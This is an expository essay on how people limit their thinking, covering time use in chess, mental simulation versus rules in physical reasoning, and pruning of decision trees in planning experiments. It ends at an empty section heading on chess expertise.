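Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used Lichess games for a stricter test of whether players stop thinking at the right moment, which is when another second would improve the current move as much as it would harm the player's later chances. To estimate the improvement, Howard matched moves by the same player, at the same stage and in similar positions, from games with different time limits.

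Howard found no significant sign that the strongest players thought for too long or too short a time. The method gives only upper and lower limits for the benefit of another second, so it could miss small errors. For the weakest players in the fastest games, another second of thought did three to six times as much harm as good. Howard roughly estimates that players thought for 40 per cent too long under the three time limits with the largest errors. People who accept 10 cents without checking make the opposite mistake.

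### Deciding how long to decide

Working out whether a thought is worthwhile also takes thought. If people had to deliberate about whether to deliberate, they might first have to deliberate about that, and so on without end. Howard cites the economist Barton Lipman, who noted in 1991 that it seems inconsistent to assume that people can't find the best action but can find the best way to look for it.

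Working out whether to think more can itself take a lot of computation. Hay and colleagues analysed a choice between one option of known value and one that a person can learn about only through repeated simulation. Their method for finding the best policy can take about four times as much computation if the penalty for each simulation is halved. Presumably nobody does this calculation before deciding whether to think about a chess move.

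People can act as if they had weighed whether more thinking is worthwhile without working it out. Lieder and Griffiths proposed in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017) that people learn from experience which way of thinking works best for each kind of problem. When they meet a similar problem, they can choose that way of thinking by intuition instead of deliberating about which to use. Chess players do something like this when they train themselves to recognise the critical positions that deserve more time.

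Howard found that stronger players use their time better, which fits this account. But stronger players also play more often and differ from weaker players in other ways, and the data can't show which of these differences matters.

A learned policy is likely to be less reliable in unfamiliar situations. Howard gives the example of a driver who has learned what to pay attention to at traffic signals, but may not know what to watch when the car spins out of control. The bat-and-ball problem may mislead people because it looks like many familiar small sums in which the first answer is right. Someone who has learned not to check such sums will usually save time, but will get this one wrong. This could explain why people don't check at first, but not why many of them keep the answer of 10 cents after learning that it is wrong.

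## When do people simulate, and when do they use a rule?

Suppose seven gears stand in a row, each meshing with the next, and the first turns clockwise. To find out which way the last one turns, a person can imagine the first gear pushing the second anticlockwise, the second pushing the third clockwise, and so on. This mental simulation gives the right answer, clockwise. A person can also use a rule as a shortcut. Neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, so if the number of gears is odd, the last one turns the same way as the first.

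In *Shuttling between depictive models and abstract rules* (1996), Daniel Schwartz and John Black studied how people move from simulating to using a rule. According to a summary by Davies (2002), with practice people answered faster, explained their answers more numerically and stopped gesturing, which suggests that they no longer imagined the gears turning. Schwartz and Black see imagery as a substitute for evidence that people can't get by looking, and people no longer need it once they trust the rule.

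The rule saves the most work when the row is long. Simulating 101 gears takes 100 steps, and a single mistake reverses the answer. Someone using the rule only has to notice that 101 is odd.

The rule works for gears in a row, but it can fail when they form a closed loop. Suppose three gears form a triangle, so that each meshes with the other two. If the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise and the third clockwise. But the third also touches the first, and two touching gears can't both turn clockwise, so the gears jam. Someone who relies on the rule will wrongly answer that the third gear turns clockwise, and so will someone who simulates the gears but stops before checking the third gear's contact with the first.

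Response times can help show which method people use. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Schwartz and Black in which people saw two gears, one with a knob and the other with a groove, and judged whether the two would meet. Imagining the rotation should take longer the further the gears have to turn, while comparing distances along the two rims should take about the same time whatever the angle. The results largely fitted these predictions. A realistic drawing encouraged people to imagine the rotation, and a diagram like a geometry problem encouraged them to compare distances.

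Simulation can also succeed where people have no reliable rule. If a narrow glass and a wide glass are the same height and contain water to the same level, the narrow one has to tilt further before it pours. With the water 2 cm below the rim, for example, a glass 4 cm wide pours at 45 degrees and a glass 8 cm wide at about 27. In a 1999 study by Schwartz, 19 of the 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses were wrong about which has to tilt further, while people who imagined tilting them did much better.

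### Running the scene forward

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people predict everyday physical events much as a video game moves its objects. A person builds a model of each object's position, shape and weight, applies simple physical rules to work out where everything will be a moment later, and then repeats this from the new positions.

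People can't see exactly where every object is, so they simulate the scene in their heads several times, with small random changes, and count the outcomes. If a tower of blocks falls in eight runs out of ten, they judge it 80 per cent likely to fall.

To test this, Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. They compared the ratings with the predictions of a computer model that shifted the blocks at random, typically by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, and added a force like a light tap. The predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings. When the model used exact physics with no random changes, the correlation was only 0.64.

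One tower would stand, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any small shift would bring it down. People rated it among the least stable, as we would expect if they imagine many slightly different versions of the tower.

A model based only on features such as the number, position and height of the blocks matched people's answers less well than simulation did. This suggests that people weren't just judging the towers by appearance, for example by treating tall ones as unstable. The feature-based model also did worse in four further experiments, including one that asked which way a tower would fall and another that asked whether a bump to a table would knock off more red or yellow blocks.

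Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's ratings that each judgement drew on three to seven simulations. The estimate is rough, but it fits the earlier calculation that a few samples are often enough.

### Lost blocks and impossible odds

If people run scenes forward like this, they should keep track of the objects, get events in the right order and give probabilities that are consistent with each other. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) tested all three in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* and found that people made errors on each. They developed the argument in a longer paper, *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (2021).

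In the first experiment, 100 people saw a tower and four collapsed piles, and had to choose the pile that the tower would produce. The other three piles were impossible because, for example, a block was missing or had changed colour. People answered only 6.3 of 14 questions correctly on average, when guessing would have given 3.5. But the tower stayed on the screen, so people could have ruled out many piles just by comparing the blocks. Their errors may therefore reflect carelessness as well as a failure of simulation.

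In the second experiment, sixty people watched the first two seconds of a race, such as two balls rolling down separate sets of ramps, and predicted which ball would reach the ground first. The researchers designed the scenes so that the eventual loser seemed to be winning when the clip stopped. The participants averaged 4.8 correct answers out of 12, which is worse than guessing. Most said they had used rules.

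People may be unable to simulate such a race. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Balaban and Ullman which found that people can track only one moving object in imagination. If so, they would have to time each ball separately or guess the winner from which ball was ahead.

In the third experiment, a pink sphere was falling towards ground with a hole in it, and a cannonball was flying towards the sphere. People estimated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. At another point, they estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. On average, they rated the second outcome about seven percentage points more likely, the same mistake people make about Linda the bank teller.

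Counting runs can't produce this error. If the sphere lands on the grass in six of ten runs, it can't be hit and then land on the grass in more than six. But this assumes that people simulate the same scene for both questions. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* that people simulate only the parts that seem relevant. Someone who hears only about the sphere might leave out the cannonball and picture the sphere dropping into the hole. Asking about the cannonball makes them include the collision that could knock the sphere clear. Bass and colleagues report an excellent fit between this model and people's answers.

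### When a rule takes over

Simulation is wasteful when a simple fact answers the question. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues give the example of shaking a closed can half full of sand. A simulation would have to follow every grain, but anyone can tell that the sand will stay in the can.

Kevin Smith and colleagues found in 2013 that people sometimes take shortcuts instead of simulating. As Davis and colleagues describe the experiment, people watched a ball bounce around a table and kept updating their guess about whether it would reach a red or a green target first. Their guesses mostly fitted a noisy simulation. But when the layout meant that every possible path reached the same target first, people gave the right answer much earlier than the simulation model predicted.

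The form of the question matters too. In a 2018 study, Smith and colleagues asked people what would happen to a swinging pendulum bob if someone cut the string. People drew very inaccurate paths but were much better at placing a bucket to catch the bob. The physics was the same in both tasks, so they must have used different knowledge or used the same knowledge differently.

Li and colleagues tried to find the point at which people stop simulating. They showed 42 students pictures of cups containing marbles and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The students guessed about 8 degrees too high on average when the true angle was small, and about 10 degrees too low when it was large. The change from overestimating to underestimating came at around 65 degrees.

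A noisy simulation fitted the guesses for small angles, while the guesses for large angles fitted a simple formula based on the cup's shape, how full it was, and the marbles' size and shape. Li and colleagues assumed that people tilt an imagined cup at a steady speed, so a larger angle takes longer to simulate. They concluded that people simulate short events and switch to a rule when the simulation would take too long. A model that switched from simulation to the formula at 68 degrees had a typical error of 10 degrees, compared with 17 for simulation alone and 12 for the formula alone.

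A simpler explanation is that students may have been unsure and kept their guesses close to the middle of the answer slider, which ran from 0 to 135 degrees and had a midpoint of 67.5. They would then overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones without changing their method. The combined model also had an advantage because Li and colleagues chose its switching point using the same answers it had to explain.

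Even if people do switch, it is unclear how they know, before running a simulation, that it will take too long. Li and colleagues leave open whether people judge this from the complexity of the scene or start simulating and then give up.

They class simulation as deliberation and the rule as intuition. This may suit the marbles, but the two distinctions don't always match. People judge block towers by simulation at a glance, often without consciously picturing the fall, whereas they have to count to use the rule for gears.

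### Adding objects just in time

A person who simulates also has to decide what to include. Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people pick the objects that will most improve their plan while keeping the number small. But to find out exactly how much an object matters, a person would have to simulate the whole scene, so choosing what to leave out would take more work than including everything.

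In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose that people build their mental model of a scene as they simulate it. Someone predicting where a ball will land after falling through obstacles would start with a model of only the ball and the floor. They would imagine the ball moving a short way, look at that part of the real scene, add any obstacle they find there, then repeat. They would gradually forget obstacles that have not been relevant for a while.

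Chen and colleagues first tested the just-in-time model on data from the 2022 research, in which people planned a route through a maze and had to move the mouse over a wall to see it. In two experiments, the model's predictions of which walls people would uncover correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier theory.

A new experiment with falling balls distinguished the two theories more clearly. Some obstacles deflected the ball without changing which of five bins it landed in. Others had a large effect on the result, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulated runs. People remembered the first kind better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they included objects in their simulation because those objects matter to the answer. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for its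 rival. People therefore seem to include whatever the imagined ball hits, whether or not it affects the answer.

When one ball falls past fixed obstacles, ignoring those it never comes near is exact pruning within each run, because they can't change where it lands. The pruning becomes heuristic when other things are moving, because a person who looks only near the ball may miss a cannonball coming from the other side of the screen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes were static, stayed in full view and had only one object to follow.

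### Going back to a rejected path

Sometimes people have to decide which possibility to follow before they have all the evidence. Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, studied this with a ball that disappears as it enters an H-shaped maze. The ball goes left or right, then up or down, and a click sounds at each turn and at the exit. People know the lengths of the arms and the ball's speed, so they can work out its path from the time between clicks.

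Suppose the ball would take 0.4 seconds to cross the left arm and 0.6 seconds to cross the right. The first interval seems to last 0.48 seconds, so a person chooses left. The two left exits are 0.3 and 0.7 seconds away, and both right exits are 0.5 seconds away. If the second interval seems to last 0.5 seconds, it fits the right exits better than either left exit, so the ball probably went right after all.

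An ideal reasoner would keep all four paths in mind and compare them at the end. A purely step-by-step reasoner would choose a side, then pick one of the exits on that side, however badly it fitted. The answers of 47 people best matched a strategy between these two, in which they chose a side first but went back to consider the other if neither exit on their side fitted well enough. Ramadan and colleagues call going back counterfactual, because the person asks what would follow if their first choice had been different.

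The eye movements of four more people fitted this account. They looked left or right early on, and were more likely to look to the other side later if they had first looked the wrong way.

Further experiments suggest why people don't follow all four paths. People did poorly when they had to track four hidden balls at once. They also judged the intervals less accurately from memory, when they saw the maze only after hearing the clicks, so going back is less useful for people who remember the clicks badly. When people could choose to reveal a hidden half of the maze, those with more accurate memories were more likely to reveal it when the ball had gone there, though the relationship was moderate.

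Ramadan and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task. The networks behaved most like people when they could attend to only one side at a time, when their memory became less accurate with each change of mind, and when they learned to choose the exit that best fitted their own imperfect measurements. Their choices matched the ideal reasoner's when going back added little noise, but they rarely went back when it added a lot. Choosing a side first is heuristic pruning, but people can partly undo it if they still remember the evidence.

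### Possibilities missing from an argument

People also leave out possibilities when they reason from statements. According to Johnson-Laird's theory, they build mental models of the situations in which a statement is true, and tend not to represent what would make it false. This saves working memory, but it leads to predictable illusions. Suppose that only one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

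- The hand contains a king or an ace, or both.
- The hand contains a queen or an ace, or both.
- The hand contains a jack or a ten, or both.

When asked whether the hand could contain an ace, most people say yes. They take the first statement, picture a hand with an ace and find that it fits. But an ace would also make the second statement true, and only one of the three can be true, so the hand can't contain an ace. To see this, a person has to consider what it would mean for the other statements to be false.

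Now suppose the question is whether the hand could contain a jack. It could, because in a hand with a jack but no king, queen or ace, the third statement would be true and the other two would be false. A person who considers only what makes each statement true gets this question right, so the shortcut can seem reliable.

Someone who forgot the words "only one" would give the same two answers, so these questions alone can't show whether people neglect what is false or lose track of the instruction.

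### Easy to imagine

In *The Simulation Heuristic* (1982), Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it happening. Imagining an event differs from recalling examples, such as couples who broke up, because people can imagine events they have never come across.

Kahneman and Tversky also used ease of imagining to explain regret. In one example, two men share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time. The other learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Almost everyone thinks the second man will be more upset, although both expected to miss their flights and both did. It is easier to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than to imagine arriving half an hour earlier.

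People can misjudge the probability of a long chain of events if they go by how easily they can imagine it. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of success. A person can easily picture every step going well, but the chance that all ten will is only about 60 per cent. A person who pictures just one course of events leaves out nearly all the ways the plan can fail.

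The heuristic could also explain the mistake about the sphere and the cannonball. The collision gives a reason for the sphere to miss the hole, so the longer story may be easier to imagine than the sphere landing on the grass. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people who said they had simulated the scene made larger errors of this kind. That result is easier to explain if people imagined one run and judged its probability by how easily it came to mind than if they counted the outcomes of many complete runs.

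## Which branches do people cut when planning ahead?

People who plan several moves ahead can't examine every sequence, so the branches they cut determine which good plans they miss. A large early loss can prompt people to cut a branch. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people stop looking beyond such a loss even when a larger gain follows it. In their task, stopping there would greatly reduce some people's total winnings but not others'.

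### Stopping at a large loss

Huys and colleagues taught 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, people could move to two others, and each of the 12 possible moves won or lost a fixed amount. One move won 140 pence, three lost a large amount, and the rest won or lost 20 pence. In each round, people started from a random box and tried to earn as much as they could in a set number of moves. The number ranged from two to eight, so a round could have up to 256 possible sequences.

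The volunteers had to know the layout well before they could start earning. They then played 24 practice rounds and 24 more that the researchers analysed. Half the time, they had to enter their last two to four moves all at once, so they couldn't see the result of one move before choosing the next.

The large loss was 140 pence for one group, 100 for a second and 70 for a third. The table compares two routes from the same box, each three moves long.

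| Large loss | Route through the loss | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 |
| 100 | −100 − 20 + 140 = 20 | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 |
| 70 | −70 − 20 + 140 = 50 | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 |

When the large loss was 140, there was always an equally good route around it, so people lost nothing by refusing to look further. When it was 70, refusing to look further cost them 70 pence in this example.

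People in the 140 group reliably chose the route that avoided the loss. Those in the 70 group could accept the loss and collect the 140 pence that followed it when they had only three moves to make. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. People gave up the most money in the 70 group, where avoiding large losses cost the most.

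### The chance of looking further

Huys and colleagues compared people's choices with several mathematical models. The simplest assumes full look-ahead, working out every sequence to the end. It predicted 77 per cent of choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People were clearly planning, but something else also affected their choices.

In the pruning model, a person may stop thinking after any move and treat the rest of the sequence as worth nothing. The value of a move is

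*Q* = *R* + (1 − *γ*) max *Q*′

Here *R* is what the move itself wins or loses, max *Q*′ is the value of the best move available afterwards, and *γ* is the probability of stopping. The model has one value of *γ* for moves with large losses and another for all other moves.

Suppose one path brings a loss of 70 points and then a gain of 140, while another brings a loss of 20 and then a gain of 20. With full look-ahead, the first is worth 70 and the second is worth 0. Now suppose the chance *γ* that a person stops looking ahead is 0.6 after the large loss and 0.2 after the small one. The first path then seems to be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, and the second −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4. The person chooses the second path and ends up 70 points worse off.

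The best-fitting model predicted 91 per cent of choices. It added pruning to full look-ahead, but it also allowed for people being drawn to boxes that had led to good results before. One move lost 20 pence but led to the box from which people could win 140. With at least two moves left, people sensibly made this move more than 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the 140, yet they still made the move about 40 per cent of the time, losing 20 pence when they could have won 20.

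For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) estimated the chance of stopping after a large loss at about 0.6 for healthy people, slightly higher than in the 2012 study. At that rate, a gain immediately after a large loss counts for only 40 per cent of its value.

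### Short-sightedness and loss aversion

People might also avoid a large loss because they don't think far ahead in general, or because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains (loss aversion). The next table applies each explanation to the two paths.

| How the person values the paths | −70, then +140 | −20, then +20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full look-ahead | 70 | 0 |
| Short-sightedness (*γ* is 0.2 after every move) | 42 | −4 |
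| Loss aversion (losses count 1.4 times as much) | 42 | −8 |
| Pruning (*γ* is 0.6 after a large loss and 0.2 otherwise) | −14 | −4 |

Only pruning makes the second path look better here, but a stronger version of either alternative could do the same. Loss aversion would do so if losses counted more than 2.4 times as much as gains. The researchers therefore had to look at many different sequences to tell the explanations apart.

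A short-sighted person neglects later moves regardless of what comes before them, so a single value of *γ* should describe their choices. Huys and colleagues found that the model with two values fitted better, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. People were also willing to lose 20 pence to win 140, which shows that they could consider the moves that followed a small loss.

Loss aversion makes a loss seem worse even if nothing follows it, whereas pruning reduces the weight of whatever comes after the loss. To allow for loss aversion, Huys and colleagues had the model estimate a separate weight for each of the four amounts from people's choices. The large loss then counted about 1.4 times as much as an equal gain, but people still seemed to prune. Adding loss aversion to the best model did not improve it enough to justify the extra complexity.

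The later study, by Faulkner and colleagues, also found pruning, but in their best model the large gain counted about three times as much as the large loss, the opposite of loss aversion. They acknowledge that the task makes it hard to separate pruning from a taste for risk. A person who hardly minds the loss but rarely looks past it may make much the same choices as someone who minds it more and looks past it more often. The finding that people prune after large losses is therefore more certain than any estimate of how often they do.

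### Subgoals and familiar routes

Huys and colleagues published a follow-up in 2015, with rounds of three to five moves. Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, explain that people used two shortcuts besides pruning. They divided long sequences into shorter ones, each with its own subgoal, and reused sequences they had worked out before.

A subgoal can save a lot of work. If a person has two options at each of six moves, there are 64 sequences to compare. If they plan the first three moves to reach a subgoal and then plan the last three, they compare only eight sequences each time, or 16 in total. But they no longer consider routes that start badly and make up for it in the second half, so using a subgoal is usually heuristic pruning.

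In the 2015 task, people mostly divided sequences so that each part ended with the move that won 140. Daniel and colleagues report that this was close to the best division, because it saved as much computation as possible while still allowing people to find the best route. People didn't always find that route.

In one five-move problem, the best route gained 140 twice and lost 70 three times, for a total of 70 points. The most popular route, which was the second best, gained 140 once and lost 20 four times, for a total of 60. Pruning helps to explain this choice, because the best route begins with a loss of 70. With the values of *γ* from the earlier example, the best route would seem to be worth about −38. Subgoals also favoured the popular route, because it had a higher total than the best route by the time each first gained 140.

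People reused different sequences depending on what they had tried early in the task. Someone who happened to find a decent route at the start might keep using it without comparing it with alternatives. When people had no familiar sequence from their current box, they tended to move one step and try to plan from there.

The 140-point move was an obvious subgoal, but many real problems have no such move. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) proposes that people choose subgoals by weighing the length of the route against the effort of planning it. Suppose the shortest route to a destination has 10 steps but takes 30 units of effort to find. Going through a landmark adds two steps but takes only 14 units of effort to plan. If a step counts as much as a unit of effort, the total is 40 for the direct route and 26 for the detour, so the landmark is a good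 subgoal. Daniel and colleagues point out, however, that finding the best set of subgoals can itself take a lot of computation.

### Pruning and mood

In the 2012 study, healthy people with more symptoms of low mood were more likely to stop planning after a large loss, but no more likely to stop after other moves. An earlier theory by Peter Dayan and Huys suggested a reason for such a link. In it, serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, helps people break off thoughts that lead to something unpleasant, and people prone to depression rely heavily on this process. If their serotonin then fell, they would prune less, think through more bad outcomes and come to see the world as worse than it is.

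Faulkner and colleagues tested the second half of this theory by comparing 30 people with depression who weren't taking antidepressants with 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned about the same amount after large losses. The results were nearly four times as likely if the groups pruned equally as if they differed. Among the depressed people, pruning had almost no relation to the severity of their symptoms.

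The original link between pruning and mild depressive symptoms in healthy people was also absent from the 2015 study. That link came from only 44 people, in an analysis with 11 other measures, so it may have been due to chance. The 2022 study was small too, and most of its patients had mild or moderate depression. It used a large loss of 140, so it can't show whether depressed people would keep pruning when doing so costs them money.

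According to Faulkner and colleagues, a 2017 brain-imaging study by Lally and colleagues found that pruning after losses involves two neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. One of these, the subgenual area, tends to be overactive in depression. Researchers therefore have reason to look for differences in depressed people's brain activity during pruning, although the 2022 study found no difference in their choices.

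### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

In the tasks so far, each move had only one possible result. When a move can have several, the decision tree grows faster, and people can also save effort by ignoring the less likely outcomes. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities*, using a game in which people flew a spaceship around six planets, gaining or losing fuel at each.

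People had three steps to collect as much fuel as possible. At each step, they could move to the next planet, which always worked, or try to jump to a more distant one. Jumps reached their target 90 per cent of the time in some rounds and 50 per cent in others. A jump that missed landed on one of the target's two neighbours, with equal probability.

Each step has four possible results, one from moving and three from jumping, so a full plan has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 branches. If people assume that every jump reaches its target, only two results remain at each step and the plan has eight branches.

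Suppose a jump's target is worth 20 points, landing on any of its neighbours loses 30, and moving to the next planet is worth 8. Someone who ignores the neighbours will always jump. That is the right choice if the jump works 90 per cent of the time, because jumping then earns 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 points on average. If the jump works only half the time, the average is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so moving would have been better.

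In simulations by Sass and colleagues, a player who planned all three steps this way did as well as a full planner when jumps were reliable, and achieved 89 per cent of the full planner's advantage over random play when they were unreliable.

In both types of round, this kind of pruning fitted the choices of 57 younger and 50 older adults better than full planning did. So people seem to have ignored the neighbouring planets even when a jump was as likely to end at one of them as at its target.

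They did still allow for the risk of jumping. In the model that Sass and colleagues preferred, people considered only the target planet but reduced its value because they might miss it. For a typical younger adult, 100 points would feel like about 75 if the jump worked 90 per cent of the time, and about 25 if it worked half the time. Older adults reduced the value much more, to about 36 and 6. In the example above, this caution would lead a younger adult to the right choice both times. But on average it lowered earnings in the simulations, because people who undervalue every jump also turn down good ones.

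### Breadth or depth

People in the spaceship game also saved effort by looking fewer steps ahead. Before their first choice, younger adults considered about 2.2 of the three steps and older adults about 1.5. Looking ahead two steps instead of three reduces the full tree from 64 branches to 16 but leaves out the last step. Ignoring unlikely outcomes leaves only eight branches and still includes the last step. In the simulations, players lost much more by looking fewer steps ahead than by ignoring unlikely outcomes.

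This result depends on the game, where unlikely outcomes mattered little because they seldom happened, while fuel from the third planet counted as much as fuel from the first. Where a rare outcome is disastrous, cutting breadth could do much more harm. People could also plan again after each step, so someone who looked only two steps ahead at first could consider the last step later. Being able to replan may explain why people planned slightly less far ahead when jumps were unreliable, since a missed jump would have made much of their plan useless.

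When a goal is far away, people may hardly plan. In a study by Ott, Marković and colleagues (2020), *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, 89 people had 15 turns to collect two types of points by accepting or refusing random offers. They earned 5 cents for reaching 10 points of one type and 10 cents for reaching 10 of both. Some offers added a point of one type and took away a point of the other, so people had to decide whether to secure one goal or keep both within reach.

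Early in a round, 42 per cent of people's choices differed from those of a program that planned perfectly. Near the end, people chose almost as well as the program. Ott and colleagues concluded that people began with a general preference for pursuing one goal or both, and switched to planning as the end approached. This may be sensible, because the early turns require the most calculation and many later offers can still change the result. The 42 per cent measures how often people departed from the best choice, not how much they lost by doing so, and an early mistake may be easy to correct.

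### Planning part of the way

A person who stops partway through a decision tree still needs some idea of what the rest is worth. In the pruning model of Huys and colleagues, the rest counts as zero. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) studied the possibility that people instead look a few steps ahead and then rely on values they have learned from experience. This approach, called plan-until-habit, combines model-based and model-free choice.

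For example, a driver might work out that the next two streets will take 3 and 4 minutes, remember that the rest of the journey usually takes 10, and estimate 17 minutes for the route. If there are roadworks three streets ahead, the estimate won't include the delay, because the remembered 10 minutes comes from ordinary days. The driver would have found the roadworks by planning one street further.

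In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) describe how the 2016 experiment tested this idea. People learned a three-step tree whose layout stayed the same while the rewards at the end kept changing. One group had two seconds to decide and the other had 0.7 seconds. Both groups appeared to combine planning with learned values, but the 0.7-second group switched to learned values after planning fewer steps.

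It's less clear that people estimate the value of what they skip when they prune after a loss. Huys and colleagues tried replacing the zero that their model assigned to a pruned branch with the average value a person had learned for the next box, but this did not improve the model enough to justify the change. When people stopped at a large loss in that task, they seem to have ignored what came next instead of making a rough guess about it.

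### Reflex or sensible economy?

Huys and colleagues call this kind of pruning Pavlovian, meaning it is an automatic reaction that continues even when it does harm. They compare it to pigeons that keep pecking a light associated with food, even when pecking means they get no food. Their main evidence is that the estimated chance of stopping after a large loss did not differ between the three groups. If people had weighed the pros and cons, those in the 70 group should have looked past large losses more often, because they had the most to gain.

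Sezener and colleagues argue that the same behaviour could come from a sensible use of limited time. In their model, a person extends the branch with the highest value of computation, and stops when no branch has a positive value of computation. Suppose the best plan so far is worth 0, and another begins with a loss. From experience, the person thinks what follows the loss is equally likely to be worth 20 or 100.

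| Loss | Possible totals | Expected gain from looking further |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −50 or 30 | 15 |
| 140 | −120 or −40 | 0 |

If the effort of looking further is equivalent to losing 5 points, the person should look beyond a loss of 70 but not a loss of 140. A large enough loss makes it unlikely that the rest of the branch could change the decision, so stopping there doesn't require a special reaction to losses.

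Sezener and colleagues say their model reproduces the finding that people prune more as the loss gets larger, whereas Huys and colleagues say that pruning was the same in every group. The two claims describe different things. People avoided routes through a loss of 140 more than routes through a loss of 70, but a fixed chance of stopping at a loss would also produce this. If that chance, *γ*, is 0.6 after either loss, a path with a gain of 140 behind the loss seems to be worth −14 when the loss is 70 and −84 when it is 140.

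To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need to know whether the chance of stopping itself changes. The 2012 estimates favour a reflex, but each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. People are more reluctant to accept a loss deeper in the tree, which could mean that they prune more when planning is harder. But Huys and colleagues showed that a fixed chance of stopping could produce the same pattern with these particular gains and losses.

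The simulations by Sezener and colleagues are not decisive either. The researchers chose the number of planning steps at random instead of letting the model stop when further thought was no longer worthwhile, so the simulations help to explain where people look but not when they stop. When the best two-move sequence included a large loss, the model found it more often than people did. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people may stop before they have used all their capacity to plan, but their example comes from the 140 group, where people could do just as well by avoiding the loss.

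In these studies, researchers had to infer what people had considered from what they chose. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway and colleagues (2022) instead had people plan a route through a network of locations whose rewards were hidden. They could click a location to reveal its reward, but each click cost money. The clicks showed which branches people examined, in what order, and when they stopped.

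The researchers had set the price of a click, so they could work out the best way to plan without guessing how much effort people were willing to make. A simple rule, such as always exploring the most promising branch next, was nearly optimal in some settings but not in others. People adapted their planning to the setting, and their behaviour was broadly closer to the optimal model than to any single rule, though it differed from the model in systematic ways.

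This is good evidence that people can choose sensibly which branches to examine. But each click has a visible cost and reveals new information. In the six-box task, people already knew the rewards and had to recall them, so a reflex against thinking about unpleasant outcomes might have had more influence.

Pruning after a loss could also be both automatic and efficient. If plans with a large early loss seldom make up for it in everyday life, people who learn to drop them without much thought will usually save effort. They may then keep dropping such plans in an experiment where large gains follow the losses, particularly if they have had only 24 rounds to learn otherwise.

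A better test would vary how much the same person loses by pruning and see whether they adjust. Sass and colleagues propose a similar test for unlikely outcomes. In their own study, people ignored these outcomes whether or not jumps were reliable. This could be a reflex, but it could also be a reasonable decision to accept a slightly worse result for an eighth of the work.

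## Do experts search further or recognise more?

Years of practice might teach a chess player to look further along the branches of the decision tree, or to recognise sooner which branches are worth searching. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how much each contributes to planning. Much of the evidence comes from chess because computer programs can evaluate each move and tournament players have an Elo rating, which is based on their results against other rated players. The average rating is about 1500, grandmasters have 2500 or more, and 200 points correspond to one standard deviation.

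### Remembering the board

In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which chess players thought aloud while choosing a move. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that these commentaries showed no difference between stronger and weaker players. The players did differ in the moves they considered. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that grandmasters soon picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never thought of the best one.

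De Groot also asked players to memorise a position and rebuild it, and the stronger players put more pieces in the right place. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test and added boards with scrambled pieces, which help show whether stronger players simply have better memories. Reingold and Sheridan explain that skill strongly affects how well people remember real positions but has little or no effect for random ones. The small advantage that sometimes remains may come from familiar arrangements that appear on random boards by chance.

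Chase and Simon proposed that chess players remember a position as a set of chunks, small patterns of pieces that often occur together. If a person can hold five items in mind, a beginner who treats each piece as an item will remember five pieces, while a master who sees groups of four will remember 20. As Russek and colleagues describe the theory, a chunk also includes typical moves and a sense of how good the pattern is. Chase and Simon estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. They proposed that knowing these patterns lets masters find a good move without calculating every possibility.

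The scrambled boards show that masters have this knowledge, but not that it is the main reason they win. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot may have tested too few players to detect a difference in how far they searched. In 1981, Neil Charness did find a small difference, with players looking about half a move further ahead for every extra 200 rating points, counting each side's moves separately. But his best players were well below grandmaster level, so search might matter less at the top.

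### Taking time away

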